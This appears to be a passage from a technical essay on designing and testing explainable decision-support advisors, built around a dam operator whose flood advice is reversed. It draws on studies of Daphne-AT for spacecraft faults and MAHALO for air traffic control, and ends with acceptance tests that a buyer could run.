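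The trauma cases resemble the dam more closely, because information arrived while the clinicians were deciding. But each case lasted about two minutes and followed a script whatever the participant chose. It included at most one recommendation for each treatment, and that recommendation never changed. In the Minecraft experiments, the robot's rules changed as the house was built, but the explanations described only its current rules, not how they differed from the previous ones.

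Demand also changed from step to step in the ADESSE taxi game, but every participant received explanations. The CHEX experiments included a changing situation and a list of changes, but no advice. None of these studies gave people a recommendation, later reversed it, and compared ways of explaining the reversal.

These results may not apply when an advisor reverses its advice, because the operator has already accepted the earlier advice. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to abandon it. An operator who has spent the morning telling the town that no water needs to be released may resist good advice to release it. She may also take the reversal as a sign that the advisor is unreliable, and give its next recommendation too little weight.

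## How do the explanation requirements shape the design of the system?

An advisor can explain only what its designers made it store and calculate. If the software at the dam overwrites the 06:00 forecast when a new one arrives, it can't show the operator at 09:00 how the two differ. Designers therefore need to decide what the system must explain to the operator before they decide how to build it.

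### From requirement to component

| What someone must be able to learn | What the system needs |
|---|---|
| What has changed since a given time | A store of dated snapshots |
| Which changes matter | A copy of the advisor that can mix old and new values |
| Why this action beats the others | Separate modules for the forecast, the values and the choice |
| Whether conditions are within the operating limits | Monitors that run independently of the advisor |
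| How the system reached an earlier piece of advice | An archive of software, settings and data, with a way to rerun them |

A snapshot holds the readings, forecasts, model version, costs, goals, settings and the text the operator saw. Each reading needs two times, the time it describes and the time it reached the system. Suppose a technician corrects a tributary's 06:00 reading from 40 to 60 cubic metres per second at 08:30. If the correction overwrites the old number, the 06:00 advice will appear to have been based on a reading of 60. If the system keeps both readings with both times, it can show that the advisor used the reading of 40 at 06:00 and that the correction arrived later.

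To find the changes that matter, the software repeats the revert test on a copy of the advisor that isn't connected to the gates. It should compare the whole ranking of actions, not only the top one, because the operator would want to know about a change that cuts the lead of "release" from ten points to one, even if the advice stays the same.

The system should keep the forecast, values and choice separate so that someone can change one without changing the others. At the dam, one module estimates the chance of each outcome, a table gives the loss from each, and a simple rule picks the action with the lowest expected loss. If a single neural network turned gauge readings directly into "release", a manager would have nowhere to enter a new loss figure. The forecasting module must also pass on the full range of outcomes, because the rule can't account for a small chance of a severe flood if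 it receives only the average inflow.

A false alarm on the International Space Station shows why monitors should compare independent evidence. On 14 January 2015, an alarm indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking into the cabin, and the crew shut themselves in the Russian segment. Other signs of a leak were missing. Ground controllers traced the alarm to a faulty indication from a data-handling unit and cleared it by restarting the unit.

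*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) adapts the incident to a ship on its way to Mars, too far from Earth for immediate help. In this proof of concept, software shuts the affected ventilation at once. A diagnostic service then ranks three explanations: a real leak, a sensing or data fault, and another problem in the temperature-control system. Shutting the ventilation before diagnosing the problem makes sense because the crew can reopen it. The dam operator can't put released water back, so if she has time, the monitors should compare the gauge with the reservoir level before she releases any.

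To reproduce old advice, the water authority needs to archive the exact software and model files and the starting value of any random-number generator. It also needs its own copy of outside forecasts, because a weather service may not keep them. If the advisor uses a rented language model, the supplier may withdraw the version that gave the advice. The authority can still keep the original text, but it can't rerun the model to investigate the advice.

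### A message in three layers

With these components, the dam's advisor could produce the following message at 09:00. The first layer is a line to act on:

> Release 200 cubic metres per second, starting by 10:00. This replaces the 06:00 advice to hold.

The second layer gives the deciding changes and the margin:

> The chance of water flowing over the dam was 5% at 06:00 and is now 30%. Releasing water is better when that chance is above 20%. Two changes together reversed the advice. Today's rain forecast rose from 30 to 55 millimetres, and the upstream gauge rose from 200 to 340 cubic metres per second. If either were still at its old value, the advice would be to hold. The expected loss is 20 points if you release and 30 if you hold. The main loss from releasing would be water for the summer. The reservoir level does not yet confirm the gauge reading. Holding is better only if you are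 more than about 83% sure that the gauge is wrong.

The third layer is the full record, which the operator can open on request. It might begin like this:

| Item | 06:00 | 09:00 | Risk with the 06:00 value | Advice with the 06:00 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast for today | 30 mm | 55 mm | 12% | Hold |
| Upstream gauge | 200 m³/s | 340 m³/s | 18% | Hold |
| Electricity price | €70 | €85 | 30% | Release |
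| Air temperature | 8 °C | 11 °C | 30% | Release |
| Forecasting model | Version 12 | Version 12 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cost of a release | 20 points | 20 points | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Further down, the record would list the remaining changes, the other releases the system considered, the monitors' results, and known gaps, such as the lack of data on sticking gates.

If the operator returns to find the reservoir almost full, the message should shrink to this:

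> Open all gates now. Water will flow over the dam at about 09:20 unless you do. Inflow has doubled since 06:00.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, similarly recommend brief explanations for air traffic controllers. When time is short, they consider it enough to show how far apart the aircraft will pass if the controller follows the advice. An expert can judge the advice from that number alone.

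A warning belongs in the short version only if it could change what the operator does in the time left. The advisor can leave out its doubt about the upstream gauge, because the water is already near the top. But if one level sensor is the only evidence that the water is that high, the short version should begin "Check the camera", since opening every gate on a false reading could flood the town.

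### How much detail can a person use?

A longer message can improve the operator's understanding but takes more effort to read. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) tests whether two mathematical quantities can predict these effects.

The study examined explanations of a reward function, the rule that gives each situation a score. Each explanation sorted the situations into groups and showed the groups as colours on a map. An explanation's complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that its groups preserve about the original situations. A single group preserves 0 bits, two equal groups preserve 1 bit, and four equal groups preserve 2 bits. Distortion is the average squared error when someone predicts each situation's score as well as possible from its group.

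Suppose four situations have scores of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1:

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 bits | 0.17 |
| 0 with 0.2, and 0.8 with 1 | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| 0 with 0.8, and 0.2 with 1 | 1 bit | 0.16 |
| Each on its own | 2 bits | 0 |

The second and third groupings are equally complex, but the second is far more accurate because it puts similar scores together.

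The information-bottleneck method finds good groupings automatically. If X is the situation, Y its score and Z its group, the method chooses the groups that maximise

I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

The first term is the information that the groups preserve about the score, and I(X; Z) is the complexity. A larger β penalises complexity more, which produces fewer and broader groups.

The researchers tested such maps in two online experiments, with 51 and 47 participants. In one, people planned a route through a grid of 25 squares to collect as many points as possible. In the other, they collected coloured samples with different values. The maps had between one and eight regions. Some grouped items by an irrelevant property, such as a square's column, so that the researchers could vary distortion without changing complexity.

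Each participant saw one map for each of two scoring rules. They ranked features by their importance to the score, planned the best route they could, and rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The table gives the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1:

| Task and scoring rule | Distortion and ranking | Distortion and route | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
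| Grid, random scores | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smoothly changing scores | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smoothly changing scores | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, scores in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Higher distortion was clearly associated with worse understanding, at least as the ranking task measured it. The link between complexity and workload was significant in only one of the four tests. It became significant in both experiments when Sanneman and colleagues combined the two scoring rules and accounted for some people giving higher workload ratings than others. The evidence that detail adds effort is therefore reasonable, but weaker than the evidence that bad grouping harms understanding.

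The method could help a designer choose the most detail operators can handle, then find the most accurate grouping at that level. But it needs the true reward function, and the exact version becomes slow on large problems. Participants also had no time limit and the scores never changed, so a designer can't take the number of lines for the dam's message directly from the figures.

Shortening a message isn't enough. A list of eight changes sorted by their effect on the advice should help the operator more than the same list sorted by instrument (rain gauges, river gauges, thermometers), though both may take equal effort to read. The weak route results in the colour task also suggest that placement matters. People saw the colour map separately from the grid where they planned their route, so they had to translate one into the other. At the dam, the predicted water level would be easier to use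 next to the gate controls than on another screen.

### Daphne, an assistant for spacecraft faults

Daphne-AT is a virtual assistant for astronauts who can't wait for help from mission control. It monitors life-support readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide. When a reading leaves its normal range, Daphne-AT alerts the crew, suggests possible causes and provides repair procedures, according to Texas A&M Engineering, part of the university that developed it.

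*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) describes a design with separate functions to help detect anomalies, diagnose them and choose an action. The assistant's main source of knowledge is a database of several hundred linked entries on components, their faults and the procedures for fixing them. The team built most of it from procedures for a NASA practice habitat.

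A crew member can accept that oxygen is falling and still question the suggested cause. But an alert that triggers only when a reading leaves its normal range will miss some changes, such as a fall from the top of the range to the bottom.

In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (2022), Josan, Dutta and colleagues had 12 people with science or engineering backgrounds deal with five faults with Daphne and five without it. The participants resolved an average of 4.1 faults with Daphne and 2.7 without it, and their workload score was lower with it (45.5 versus 66.0). They also rated their own situation awareness higher with Daphne (5.2 versus 4.4), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the study compared Daphne with no assistant, it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from Daphne's explanations and how much from its diagnoses.

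The benefit did not clearly carry over to NASA's practice habitat in Houston, where crews of four lived for 45 days. Texas A&M Engineering reports that Daphne did not significantly change how long these engineers, pilots and other professionals took to resolve faults. Selva attributes part of the difference between the crews' and students' results to the crews' training and experience. That is plausible, and it gives buyers a good reason to test an advisor on their own staff instead of relying on results from students.

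Daphne's speech recognition also became much less accurate in the habitat, probably because of echoes, according to *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022). The team dropped the speech interface for that series of missions, although crew members needed to talk to Daphne while their hands were busy with equipment.

More basically, the first version couldn't use anything the crew observed. Dutta and colleagues planned a version that could ask for evidence. If a clogged filter and a faulty sensor would produce the same readings, Daphne would ask someone to look at the filter and would then update its diagnosis. The dam's operator needs a similar way to tell the advisor that the building crew has left or that a technician is testing a gauge. The advisor should store her report with its source and time, like any other input.

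Two later experiments examined the explanations themselves. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) gave 30 people an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy, and each person used it once with explanations and once without. People performed better and reported more trust with explanations. The assistant's accuracy affected their performance but had no significant effect on their trust. With only about ten people per accuracy level, the study could have missed a moderate effect of accuracy on trust, but the result is still reason for concern that explanations may raise trust in an assistant that doesn't deserve it.

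*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared verbal likelihoods with numerical ones that came with detailed justifications. The detailed version helped most when the diagnosis was uncertain. The experiment changed the numbers and the justifications together, so either could have caused the benefit. For the dam, this result supports opening the second layer automatically when the margin between options is small and leaving it closed when one option is far ahead.

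### MAHALO, an advisor for air traffic controllers

MAHALO, a European research project, built an advisor that detects when two aircraft will come too close and recommends a new heading for one of them. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested it with 34 working air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results from 32 of them.

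The controllers saw the advice in three forms:

- a line showing the recommended heading
- the same line with a diagram of possible speeds and headings, which marked the unsafe ones in red
- the line and diagram with a written explanation, including how far apart the aircraft would pass

The researchers also varied the source of the advice. One version imitated the individual controller's habits, another imitated the group's, and a third ignored both and looked for the best solution by fixed criteria. To learn these habits, the researchers had each controller solve 36 conflicts several weeks earlier. This was too little data to train a reliable model of each person, so they built the individual versions from consistent patterns in the controllers' solutions.

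Controllers responded better to advice that resembled their own solutions, especially when it kept aircraft about as far apart as they preferred. The amount of explanation had no significant effect overall, but explanation helped controllers compare the advice with their preferences, so they responded better when the two matched.

Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that an explanation isn't required as long as the system does the right thing. But their experiment varied how closely advice matched a controller's preferences, and controllers sometimes prefer the wrong solution. At 09:00 the dam operator still prefers to hold because she is thinking of the river as it was at 06:00, so she would easily accept advice to hold even though it would be wrong.

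Their more specific guidelines fit the dam better. They think an explanation is most needed when the system and the person disagree, and they recommend giving advice before the person has decided. They also warn that more explanation may lower acceptance, which could be an improvement if the advisor sometimes makes mistakes.

MAHALO's controls are also worth copying. A controller could accept the heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. In the Swedish trial, the controller could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft. A developer can learn more from a record of these choices than from a record of only whether the advice was accepted. If operators at the dam regularly release 150 cubic metres per second when the advice is 200, they may know something that the advisor's calculations leave out.

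### What do explanations cost?

The advisor should show its recommendation immediately, with a note that the revert tests are still running, and add the deciding changes when the tests finish. These tests can take minutes. With eight changed inputs, the software needs 8 runs to undo each change alone and another 28 to undo every pair. At ten seconds per run, that takes six minutes on one computer. Other explanation methods can also be slow. In computational experiments with taxi and wildfire advisors, Schleibaum and colleagues found that SHAP took more than two minutes to explain the whole system for most of their models, while LIME and their own method, ADESSE, needed only a few seconds.

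Forecasts take much more storage than readings. Suppose the dam's system saves 200 readings every five minutes, at 8 bytes each. These would take about 170 megabytes a year, which would fit on a phone. If the system also saves four weather forecasts a day, at 2 gigabytes each, it would need about 2.9 terabytes a year. Saving only the part of each forecast that covers the land above the reservoir would greatly reduce this.

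Separate modules may make the advice less accurate, because a single network can learn to use details that one module doesn't pass to the next. But accuracy may not drop at all, as Rudin's examples of readable models suggest. A buyer can find out by running both designs on the same past storms and comparing the total losses. For advisors that imitate the user, Cocchioni and colleagues warn that copying one controller's habits could make the whole air traffic system less efficient.

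Finally, the explanation requirements give developers more to validate, because the snapshot store can lose a reading, the test copy can differ from the live system, and the text can misstate a correct calculation. Developers have to check the explanations again, as well as the forecasts, for each new version of the forecasting model. Daphne's speech interface shows that some of this validation has to happen where people will use the system.

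### Acceptance tests for a buyer

A water authority could run the following tests before paying for the advisor. Before testing, it should set the pass marks based on how much harm a mistake could do.

| Test | What the buyer does | What the buyer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Rerun 200 pieces of past advice from the archive | Share with the same action and the same margin |
| Change report | Plant known changes in old data, including pairs that reverse the advice only together | Share of deciding changes reported, and share of reported changes that didn't matter |
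| Faults | Make a simulated gauge stick, drift or jump | Share flagged as possible faults, and number of false alarms a month |
| Reasons | Alter factors that the explanation cites, and others that it omits | Share of cited factors that shift the margin as described, and number of omitted ones that reverse the advice |
| Operating limits | Feed in conditions outside the limits | Share that trigger a warning, and minutes left to act |
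| Speed | Send new data during a simulated storm | Time until the first line appears, and until the deciding changes appear |
| Understanding | Bring operators back after three hours away, freeze the simulation and ask what has changed, as in SAGAT | Share of correct answers, and seconds needed to read the message |
| Workload | Give operators their usual other tasks during the storm | Score on the NASA Task Load Index, and errors in the other tasks |
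| Decisions | Include bad advice, and compare the full message with the recommendation alone | Share of good advice accepted, and share of bad advice rejected |

Several tests measure two things because an advisor could otherwise pass by going to an extreme, such as listing every change.

An advisor that sometimes misses deciding changes can still get a perfect score on a small test. Suppose the buyer plants 60 such changes and the advisor reports them all. An advisor that misses 5% of such changes would have about a 4.6% chance of doing this (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so the buyer can be fairly confident only that the advisor misses no more than about 5% of changes like those in the test. To lower that figure to 1%, the buyer would need to plant about 300 changes, and the advisor would need to report them all.

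The overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* follows up earlier experiments in which air traffic controllers rejected 25% of their own past solutions when these were disguised and the controllers believed they came from a machine. A supplier that promises 95% acceptance is promising that operators will accept the system's advice more often than these controllers accepted their own solutions, which could be a sign of overreliance.
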